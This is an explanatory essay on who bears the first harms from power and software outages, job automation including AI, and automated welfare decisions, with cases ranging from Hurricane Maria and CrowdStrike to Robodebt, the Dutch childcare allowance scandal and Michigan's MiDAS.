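Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut power to all 1.57 million electricity customers. A month later, only 18 per cent had it back (US Energy Information Administration, *Puerto Rico's electricity service is slow to return after Hurricane Maria*, 2017). Rich and poor customers all lost power, so any inequality had to come from what happened afterwards.

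Parts of the San Juan area had electricity within days, but many rural and poorer communities waited more than 300 days for repair crews. According to NASA, researchers found prolonged outages in 41 per cent of rural municipalities and 29 per cent of urban ones. *Puerto Rico Grid Collapse Case Study* (Hosein, 2025) reports that the last neighbourhood got power back after 328 days. The last customers to be reconnected were a family in the mountains near Ponce, and MPR News (2018) reported that workers had spent more than two weeks building roads to reach them.

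There is a practical reason for this order. Suppose a crew can reconnect either 500 homes in a suburb or five in the mountains in one day. Starting with the suburb reduces the total hours that homes go without power, but if crews always do this, isolated homes will always come last. Politics may also have played a part, since communities that had given the governing party less support were less likely to get priority. Socially vulnerable communities were also less likely to get it.

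*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on deaths. It estimated excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 using records going back to 2010, and accounted for age, sex, season and how developed each municipality was.

About 2,975 more people died than expected in the six months after Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017. People in every part of the island faced a higher risk during the first two months (Medical Xpress, 2018), but the increase was larger and lasted longer in poorer places. In the least developed municipalities, 143 people died for every 100 expected deaths, and the risk remained high for the full six months, while elsewhere it fell sooner.

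The estimate of excess deaths depends heavily on how many people left the island. When Santos-Burgoa and colleagues assumed that the population had followed earlier census estimates, they found only 1,191 excess deaths. The hurricane also destroyed homes and blocked roads, so we cannot attribute all these deaths to the power cut. Harvard researchers found that delayed or interrupted medical care accounted for about a third of the deaths estimated from their household survey, according to a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

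A newer study found no clear link with poverty. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, mapped deaths from chronic disease across much smaller areas to find clusters that appeared only after the storm. Areas with more poverty had 0.87 times the odds of being in a new cluster, with a margin of error from 0.47 to 1.60. The odds more than doubled for areas with many old people, large blocks of flats or households without cars.

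Crowded areas had much lower odds. Cowan and colleagues suggest that people with chronic illnesses may get more help when they live with several others. If so, crowding can protect people in a blackout even though it helps viruses spread.

Cowan and colleagues used death rates without adjusting for age, so places with many old residents would tend to have high death rates whatever their income. Their margin of error is also wide enough to allow a moderate effect of poverty, and lacking a car can itself be a sign of low income. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues adjusted for age and compared deaths with an expected number, so their study is better evidence on whether poorer places suffered a larger increase in deaths. But both studies compared places, not individuals.

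### Ten hours in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, a blackout left more than 50 million people without electricity, mainly in Spain and Portugal, as González del Pozo reports in *Social profiles and response patterns during the 2025 Iberian Peninsula power outage*. It lasted about ten hours in mild weather, so savings or a well-insulated home had less chance to make a difference.

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that 167 more people than expected died in Spain from the day of the blackout to two days after it (plausible range 28 to 300). Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of these deaths. Portugal had no clear increase. Spain had none over the whole week, possibly because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

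Konstantinoudis and Riou also compared excess deaths with economic output per person in each region and found no clear relationship. Averages over such large regions are only weak evidence that income made no difference. Spain's own mortality monitoring gave a similar total of 147 excess deaths, but in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found the clearest increase among people aged 65 to 84. In both results, age predicted death in this blackout better than regional income did.

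Power also did not return in a simple order from rich to poor. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia, one of the country's poorest regions, had power back by about 5 p.m., while other areas waited longer. Grid operators had restored about 99 per cent of Spain's supply by 7 a.m. the next day. Konstantinoudis and Riou had no detailed local restoration times, so they could not test whether longer outages caused more deaths.

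### A security update and a food card

A power cut affects everyone on the same circuit, but a software failure can affect a much narrower group. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers, according to Nadeau in *Recent CrowdStrike outage*, but they belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. The Star's *How a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world* (2024) describes such customers as risk-averse organisations that had bought the software to protect themselves.

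The direct losses therefore fell first on organisations with money and advanced computer systems. Babalola's *When Giants Stumble* notes that more than half of the 1,000 largest US companies used the product, and Delta Air Lines estimated that the outage had cost it about $500 million. A small shop that took cash and did not use the product could stay open. Its owner could still suffer if she needed a hospital whose computers were down, so counting the crashed machines does not identify everyone who depended on them.

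On 12 October 2013, a failure at Xerox disabled the cards that low-income Americans use to buy groceries with federal food aid (SNAP, or food stamps). ABC7 Chicago's *Food stamp cards working again, Xerox says* (2013) reported that a routine test of backup systems had caused the problem. It affected people across 17 states, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Access restored for food stamp users*. The outage began at about 11 a.m., by Louisiana's account, and Xerox said late that evening that all users had access again.

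Only low-income households qualify for food stamps, so almost everyone who lost the use of a card in the outage was poor. A better-off shopper whose bank card fails can often use another one, but many food stamp recipients had no such alternative, and the official substitutes were limited. Shops in Ohio could use a manual process that let each customer spend up to $50. Shops in Illinois would normally have phoned a backup number to check a customer's balance, but ABC7 New York's *EBT food stamp system restored after outage* reported that the same outage had made balances unavailable.

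Some shops in Louisiana kept accepting SNAP cards without checking balances. In *DCFS Pursues Disqualification of SNAP Recipients Who Misused Benefits During Outage*, the state's social services department said it would not reimburse purchases above a card's balance. It also sought to remove some recipients from the programme. For them, a technical fault that lasted less than a day could have led to a much longer loss of food aid.

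A similar failure hit cards run by another company, Conduent, in several states on a Sunday in August 2022. Ellen Vollinger of the Food Research & Action Center, an anti-poverty group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that the outage would leave some people unable to buy essential groceries.

### Households with no connection to lose

Some of the world's poorest people would hardly notice a grid failure. A farming family that has no electricity at home, cooks with wood and draws water from a well can still cook and get water when a power station shuts down. Poverty can reduce exposure to this kind of hazard almost to zero, though it also means living every day without electric light, refrigeration or powered tools.

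The protection is also incomplete. The nearest clinic may need electricity to keep vaccines cold, and the family may receive money from a relative by mobile phone, which would stop if the network failed. A breakdown of world trade could affect them too if they buy imported fuel or fertiliser.

A household that lives without electricity and a rich household with solar panels and batteries may both have light or heat on the first night of a blackout. The rich household normally uses the grid and has paid for a substitute, while the other is protected only because it goes without electricity the rest of the time.

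### AI-run infrastructure

In these failures, people were exposed if they relied on the system, and how vulnerable they were depended largely on whether they had a substitute. If the same holds for AI-run infrastructure, the first to lose service will be the customers of whichever organisations adopt AI first. Those organisations could be large banks and well-funded hospitals, as in the CrowdStrike outage, or a welfare agency that wants to cut costs. If many organisations use the same model, one fault could disable them all at once.

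Poorer people would be most vulnerable where AI had replaced the alternatives they relied on. A company can pay for a second supplier, but someone who receives benefits usually can't choose another welfare agency. Keeping staff, cash payments or paper vouchers would help only if they could work without the AI system. The phone line in Illinois was a poor backup because it needed the same data as the cards. Criminals exploit the same lack of alternatives when they use ransomware to lock the computers of a hospital or payment company.

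AI could also make blackouts fairer. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told Skibell and Lee that the existing system could process only a couple of thousand smart-meter requests a day, when the crisis required millions. Software that could switch power on and off at individual homes, together with smaller circuits, would let a utility rotate short outages and keep power on for people with medical equipment.

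Who suffered first would depend largely on what the utility told the software to minimise. Suppose an hour without power costs a business district $100,000 and a poor residential district $4,000. Software that minimised financial losses could cut off the homes for 24 hours, at a cost of $96,000, rather than cut off the businesses for one hour. That calculation would miss much of the harm if the homes were growing colder and someone inside needed an oxygen machine. A limit on how long any home could go without power would prevent such a long outage, even if it raised the total financial cost.

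## Who loses work first when machines can do it?

Losing work can hurt people without savings more than a night without power, because they depend on their next wage. Most people who lose a job find another, so job loss becomes a severe AI harm only when large numbers of people can't, or when the work they find leaves them destitute. AI's effect on jobs is recent and hard to measure, but economists have studied earlier machines in enough detail to say who lost work and who recovered.

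### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In 1920, most American telephone calls went through an operator, who connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. Operators were mostly young women, and at any one time about one in 25 working women aged 16 to 20 had the job. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving over half of the US network, and callers began dialling numbers themselves.

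*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses census records to compare towns before and after their telephone service switched from manual to mechanical operation. The comparison relies on similar towns having switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, switched in 1939. The dates come from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. The main sample is 2,846 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

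The researchers also followed individual operators over ten years. Many had married and taken a new surname by the next census, so the researchers used family trees on a genealogy website to find them. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood, and with operators in towns that still used switchboards.

Ten years later, existing operators were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been, and about 4 points less likely to be working at all. Those who were over 25 at the start of the decade were about 7 points less likely to be working. The women who still had jobs had moved towards occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less.

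A government survey published in 1933 gives some idea of what happened in the first year. Of 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities, the telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33. Neither had hired the remaining 27, more than a third. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. The share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed. More became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Many of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers had found new uses for workers who were now easier to hire.

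This recovery is less certain than the losses. The margin of error for young women's employment runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so every lost operator job could have meant one fewer young woman in work. The new jobs were also slightly worse on average, especially for women under 21, many of whom became waitresses. Fewer new jobs appeared in manufacturing towns and during the Great Depression.

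About nine in ten telephone operators were white, American-born women, and they earned about as much as typists, so the first people to lose work were not the poorest. The largest losses fell on older career operators, while new workers mostly avoided them because there was demand for their work in other offices. Workers displaced by AI may not have that alternative, because language models can do much of the clerical work those new workers found.

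### Robots in factory towns

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied the effects of industrial robots from 1990 to 2007 in 722 US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. The country gained about one robot for every thousand workers in that period.

Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each area's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. An area full of car factories had a high predicted exposure, whatever its own managers had decided. Comparing areas by how many robots they actually had could mislead, because a factory might buy robots when its local workforce is shrinking anyway.

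In areas that gained one robot per thousand workers, the share of people with a job fell by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages fell by 0.77 per cent, compared with areas that gained none. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs per robot. Many of those jobs were outside the factories, because people who lost wages spent less in local shops and on building work and personal services.

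The national loss was smaller than the local one, at about 3.3 jobs per robot, because people elsewhere benefited from cheaper goods and higher profits. The national estimate is less certain because it depends on a model of trade between areas.

The job losses were greatest among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who moved materials around factories. The fall in wages was statistically clear only in the bottom 35 per cent of the wage distribution. Among workers without a degree it was clear up to the 85th percentile, and among graduates only in the bottom 15 per cent. These results describe the distribution of wages in each area, not changes in individual workers' pay, but they fit better than the telephone case with the claim that poorer workers lose first.

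When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the study period to 2014, the fall in employment was about 40 per cent smaller and the fall in wages about 40 per cent larger. They suggest that some jobs may have returned as pay fell. Employment figures could therefore make a factory town appear to have recovered while its residents still earned less than they would have without the robots.

### Who is exposed to AI and who could find other work?

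Well-paid office workers have more reason to worry about AI than welders do. Economists usually measure a job's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that a language model could help with, and professional and clerical jobs rank highest on that measure. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) asked how well people in those jobs could cope with losing them.

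They gave 356 occupations, covering 95.9 per cent of US workers, a score for adaptive capacity based on four things:

- *Savings*: the typical worker's wealth after debts, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles.
- *Transferable skills*: how closely the occupation's skills match those that other jobs require.
- *Location*: whether its workers tend to live in places with many jobs per square mile.
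- *Age*: the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The skills measure is a weighted average:

Transferability = Σ (jobs × similarity × growth) / Σ (jobs × growth)

The sum runs over all the occupations a worker might move to. "Growth" is one plus the occupation's projected growth rate, so a shrinking occupation counts for less. Suppose a clerk could move to only two occupations, each with a million jobs, and her skills had a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.5 to the second. If neither were projected to grow or shrink, her score would be 0.7. If the first were projected to shrink by 20 per cent, her score would fall to 0.68.

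Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weight and ranked the occupations. Exposure and adaptive capacity had a correlation of 0.5, mainly because people in highly exposed jobs tend to have more savings. The table groups the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs by the adaptive capacity of their occupation.

| Adaptive capacity | Highly exposed workers | Examples |
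|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 26.5 million | Marketing managers, web developers, financial analysts |
| Below the median but above the bottom quarter | 4.5 million | Receptionists, interpreters, legal secretaries |
| Bottom quarter | 6.1 million | Office clerks, general secretaries, payroll clerks |

Office clerks and general secretaries make up more than two-thirds of the 6.1 million. Women hold about 86 per cent of these jobs, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The jobs make up an unusually large share of employment in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many administrators.

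The 6.1 million workers with highly exposed jobs and low adaptive capacity are 4.2 per cent of the workers covered, which implies a total of about 145 million. About 36 million of that total are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and only about one in six of them has a highly exposed job. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, it would be one in four. Most American workers who would struggle to recover from losing a job do work that language models are less able to do.

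The scores describe occupations, so they don't capture differences between the people in them. A secretary whose husband earns a good salary is safer than her occupation's score suggests, and a web developer with large debts is less safe. In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"* (2025), a response to an earlier draft, the Northwestern economist Dimitris Papanikolaou suggested including housing wealth, since it is many families' main form of saving. He also pointed out that younger workers have more to lose in one respect, because most of their lifetime earnings are still ahead of them.

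His main objection was that workers whose jobs are exposed to AI won't necessarily lose them. Tractors reduced the demand for farm workers because they could do so much of the work. Software that handles an economist's expense claims only frees time for research, and might make economists more worth hiring. Employment could therefore change differently in two occupations with the same average exposure if AI affects a few tasks in one and nearly all of them in the other.

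Growing demand for an occupation does not protect everyone already in it either. Papanikolaou describes a study he co-wrote of US workers from 1980 to 2010, in which technologies that increased demand for an occupation raised the earnings of new entrants but modestly lowered those of existing workers. The losses were largest for older workers and those paid more than others in the same occupation, probably because their skills were specific to the old way of working.

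A more serious limitation for judging severe AI harm is that the index's evidence comes mostly from cases in which one employer or industry cut jobs while others kept hiring. Manning and colleagues caution that if AI affected many related jobs at once, the availability of work could matter more than a person's own characteristics. A payroll clerk can normally use her skills in an insurance office, but this would not help if the insurer were replacing its clerks too. Her savings would still support her for a while. The exposure ratings also date from the GPT-4 period, and later models can do more.

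### Young Americans whom nobody hired

Payroll records give some evidence of who has lost work so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

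They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4 per cent.

Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

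The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs were no more likely than before to leave or be dismissed. This kind of loss is easy to overlook because nobody receives a redundancy notice. In the United States, a graduate who has never had a job also generally can't claim unemployment insurance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people used Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tended to hand whole tasks to the model. It did not show a similar decline where users tended to get help with their own work, and employment of workers over 40 grew faster there. One possible reason is that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures than at what they learn through years of practice, and beginners have more of the first kind of knowledge to offer.

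It is still uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require a degree, and graduates may have had other problems, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. In the main regression, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved this difference to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the adjusted difference was 6 points and no longer statistically significant.

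But the adjustment could remove too much. If AI replaces graduates because it can do what they learned at university, then a high share of graduates is part of the reason an occupation is affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as ends of a range.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline afterwards was likely. But their relative position had returned to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and then kept falling for more than three years. Rising interest rates do not explain the gap, and it persists when technology firms are excluded.

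A stronger reason for caution is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In ADP's payroll records, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. ADP's records over-represent large firms, which may have cut back on beginners more than small ones did. The payroll figures are strong evidence about those firms but weaker evidence about the whole country.

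In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs extends to people as old as 30. Experience may therefore protect receptionists and clerks less than lawyers or engineers. A 29-year-old clerk with rent to pay and few savings is also closer to the economic margin than a 23-year-old graduate who can live with her parents.

Findings from other countries are mixed. France's central bank reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had dropped more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, though it detected no fall in total employment (Banque de France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*). This resembles the American pattern. Statistics Canada, however, found little sign that AI had cut hiring broadly (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving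 youth hiring decline*, 2026). Canadian employers were also hiring fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak market for all beginners could explain part of the apparent effect of AI.

The young escaped the worst of telephone automation because employers elsewhere created jobs for them. With AI, jobs in less exposed occupations have offset most of the losses, but not all. Total employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 at the ADP firms was about 2 per cent lower than in November 2022, while every older age group gained jobs over the same period.

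### Jobs in rich and poor countries

A job in a high-income country is over three times as likely to be exposed to AI as one in a poorer country, according to World Bank figures from 2026. The International Labour Organization found a similar ratio in 2025, estimating that 34 per cent of jobs in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income countries had some exposure to generative AI.

The difference is mostly due to the kind of work people do. In low-income countries, many people farm, trade in markets or build houses, and a language model can do little of that. Poor internet connections also slow the adoption of AI in offices that could use it.

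In poor countries, the jobs exposed to automation are often among the best available, such as those in banks, ministries and telephone companies. A bank clerk in Kampala is well paid by local standards, and her salary may support her parents and pay her younger brothers' school fees. If she lost her job, the poorest members of her family could suffer even though they had never worked with a computer.

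She would also have less help, since few workers in low-income countries have unemployment insurance, and there may be no other office job nearby. Workers in these countries could therefore have the larger expected loss, even though a smaller share of their jobs is exposed. On the ILO's figures, that would happen if each lost job did more than about three times as much damage there as in high-income countries. No study has measured that ratio for AI.

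### Call centres, freelancers and data labelling

Some workers in poorer countries do office work for clients in rich ones. Companies could send this work abroad because it consists of text, speech or images that pass through a computer, which also makes it easy to automate. These workers get little protection from living in a country where only a small share of jobs is exposed to automation.

The largest group works in call centres and other outsourced services. The industry employs about 1.8 million people in the Philippines, many of them graduates who earn more than most Filipino workers. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studied about 5,000 customer support agents, mostly in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, they resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and beginners gained much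 more than experienced agents.

That helps beginners as long as their employer still needs as many of them. But if the number of calls stays the same, a team that works 15 per cent faster needs about 13 per cent fewer hours. Newer systems can answer customers without a human agent. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, though it began recruiting people for customer service again the following year.

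When a company stops buying outsourced work, the job losses may not appear in its payroll or in its country's employment figures. An American firm could end a contract with a call centre in Manila without dismissing any Americans. Payroll studies such as the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues would not count the jobs lost in Manila.

Freelancers can lose work even faster, because clients don't have to give notice. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers on the website Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the occupations ChatGPT affected most, such as writing, freelancers received about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Those with the best records fared no better. These are early effects of a much weaker model than those available now, and the figures combine freelancers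 in rich and poor countries.

Data labelling is the closest of these jobs to economically marginal work. Labellers mark what is in a picture or whether a piece of text is offensive, and developers use the results to train AI. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned about $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI through a contractor. Many labellers have no employment contract and get paid by the task.

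AI can now do much of the simpler labelling. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT classified tweets and news articles more accurately than workers hired online, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Demand has moved towards specialists such as doctors and programmers, who can check answers that an ordinary labeller could not.

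Labellers can also lose their income for reasons that have little to do with automation. In March 2024, Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, cut off workers in Kenya and several other countries with little notice or explanation. Workers in that position get no severance pay and often have no local employer who needs their skills.

No survey tracks outsourced workers across countries the way payroll records track Americans, so the size of their losses is unknown. But they are a plausible exception to the rule that people in jobs highly exposed to AI have more means to recover. They face roughly the same exposure as office workers in rich countries and have much less to live on if the work stops.

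### The youngest, the middle and the poorest

Present evidence suggests that young people looking for their first office job and freelancers who sell writing and similar services are the most likely to have lost work to AI first. Most come from neither the richest nor the poorest households. The evidence about young people is strongest for large American firms, and Canada's experience suggests that AI is not responsible for every fall in hiring.

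Young workers can be affected first without being affected worst. Someone who starts her career in a bad year can earn less for years afterwards, but she has time to change direction. Research that Manning and Aguirre cite found that Americans aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44. If employers move from hiring fewer beginners to dismissing existing staff, older clerks with few savings would probably lose more and recover more slowly, as older telephone operators did.

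People in the lower middle of the income distribution seem most at risk of a lasting loss, because they have jobs that AI can do and earn too little to get through a long search for another. Call-centre workers and clerks in poorer countries are in a similar position. The very poorest, such as farm labourers and street vendors, have so far been among the least exposed.

### If robots become cheap

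Language models do not threaten most manual jobs, but robots that could clean rooms, pack boxes and pick fruit would put many of the lowest-paid workers in rich countries at risk, including people who had moved into manual jobs after losing clerical ones. The wage losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in factory towns are the best available guide to who would suffer.

Even when a robot can do a job, employers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model use it only if it saves money. One robot in the model does the work of about three people, so if it cost $30,000 a year, it would cost $10,000 for each worker it replaced. Replacing cleaners paid $30,000 each in the United States would save two-thirds of the cost of employing them. In a poor country where cleaners are paid $2,000, the robot would cost five times as much as the workers it replaced, and employers would save money only if its price fell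 below $6,000 a year.

Low wages would therefore protect the world's poorest workers for a while, but not those who make goods for export. A clothing company could close its factory in Bangladesh and open one full of robots near its customers in Europe. The sewing-machine operators would lose their jobs even though robots were still too expensive to replace them in Bangladesh. Most of them are women, and many left villages where the alternative was unpaid farm work.

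Farmers could lose income in the same way if robots abroad grew the same crops for less. Poor families who buy most of their food would gain from the lower prices, provided they still had something to sell. If machines could do every kind of work more cheaply, people could not keep their jobs even by accepting very low wages, and their survival would depend on what they owned or what others chose to give them.

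## Are poor people the first to live under automated government decisions?

People who lose their jobs often need money from the state, and in many countries software helps decide whether they get it. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that American governments try such systems first on poor people because officials expect them to cause little political trouble. Someone who depends on a payment can't refuse to deal with the office that issues it, and may not be able to afford a lawyer when that office makes a mistake.

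Another explanation is that governments automate work that involves millions of similar cases and records already on computers. Benefits fit that description, but so does income tax, which richer people pay. If poor people's lack of power is the reason, we would expect governments to automate benefits before taxes, and mistakes about benefits to last longer.

### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

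Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government used an automated process known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. A person's entitlement depended on her earnings each fortnight, but the government took her yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what she had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and correctly reports no earnings. Her yearly income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 every time she claimed. If the rules cut benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the department would calculate an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total, even though she owes nothing.

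Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against such debts as a tribunal member, says in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the department's own data showed steady earnings for only 7 per cent of recipients. In a 2014 internal analysis, just over 95 per cent of debts based on averaging differed from those staff had worked out by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of those people may still have owed something, so the debts were not necessarily wholly false.

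The government eventually admitted that it had no legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts these debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The judge referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

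In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year did not mention averaging and said no change in the law was necessary. The commission also found very little fraud in the welfare system, despite what ministers had told the public.

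### Why Robodebt lasted more than four years

A creditor normally has to show that a debt exists. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the gap between the two income figures, and if they didn't, the department treated the averaged income as their actual income. Its checks went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a casual worker might have needed payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. The department could then take the money it claimed from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

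Recipients could appeal to a tribunal for free, but they needed time, records and some reason to think the government had miscalculated. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge noted that many recipients were vulnerable and "ill-equipped" to understand or challenge the debts. Carney estimates that the tribunal dealt with only 5 in every 10,000 unlawful debts, or about 400 of the 794,000 he counts.

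Those who did appeal often won, but the department could cancel one person's debt and keep collecting from everyone else. The tribunal heard these cases in private, and by Carney's count the government left 220 rulings against averaging unchallenged. If the government had appealed, the legal question would have become public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing such rulings when they involve significant points of law.

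Senior officials did learn of the problem, but some kept it from people who could have ended the scheme. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that Robodebt complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled him during that investigation, and that another had misled a second department while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corruption.

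Compensation has been slow too. About 125,000 people have registered for a share of A$475 million, according to SBS News. Those who choose an individual assessment may not be paid until July 2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began.

### A missing signature in the Netherlands

Robodebt affected only people who had claimed benefits, so it cannot show how the same mistake would have affected richer people. The Dutch childcare allowance is a better comparison because middle-class parents also receive it, though in smaller amounts.

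The tax office could reclaim a whole year's childcare allowance over a single error, such as a missing signature. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, calls this the "all or nothing" approach. If a parent received €10,000 but failed to pay €400 of her own share of the fees, the tax office could demand the full €10,000, even though she had already spent it on childcare. If it also accused her of malice or gross negligence, it would refuse her a repayment plan suited to her income, and she would have to repay about €417 a month for two years. A common reason for that accusation was late reporting of the end of childcare.

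The allowance was larger for people with lower incomes, so the poorest parents generally faced the largest demands. This is good evidence that they lost more relative to their means, but it doesn't show that they were more likely to face a demand, since the inquiry gives no rates by income.

Around 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros each, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) gave a higher count, tens of thousands of wrongly accused parents, and reported that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The debts may not have caused every removal, since some of those families may have had other problems.

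From 2013, the tax office more widely used a self-learning model to choose applications for extra checks. The model used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, an indicator that the data protection authority later judged discriminatory. But the model did not choose the penalty. Staff also stopped payments to whole groups of parents for using a childcare agency under suspicion. Tax officials assumed that 80 per cent of such parents were in the wrong, but had no figures to support this.

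In 2009 the state's own lawyer advised that the tax office could reclaim a smaller sum, but the tax office chose the harsher approach, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Parents who objected waited a long time for an answer, and the review was not independent of the first assessor. The tax office also had a financial reason to continue, because it had to recoup the €25 million a year it received for extra checks.

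Complaints reached ministers, who mostly took them for isolated cases. Parents had written to the social affairs minister as early as 2013, but the government did not recognise the scale of the problem until 2019. Meanwhile, spending cuts and the move to digital services had reduced the help available to people who struggled with forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report* (2024), which covers a second parliamentary inquiry.

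### Michigan's computer-made fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide, without human review, whether claimants had committed fraud. Many of the claimants had not been poor while they were working, but they had just lost their wages when the accusations came.

The state later reviewed fraud findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 93 per cent of them, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people, according to Government Technology. The error rate for all claims would be much lower, because the 93 per cent covers only fraud findings. Some people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

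Human involvement reduced the errors, but many remained. Staff had played some part in another 28,000 findings. About halfway through its review of those, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 47.5 per cent, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

In 72 per cent of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter of a year, almost the same mistake Australia's government made. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost her job would seem to have earned $500 in each of 13 weeks, including the eight in which she claimed benefits. The agency could uphold such findings only if an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't.

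Claimants had 30 days to contest a fraud finding, but the state's Auditor General found that many had never received notice. The state could then take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds (Michigan Public, 2016).

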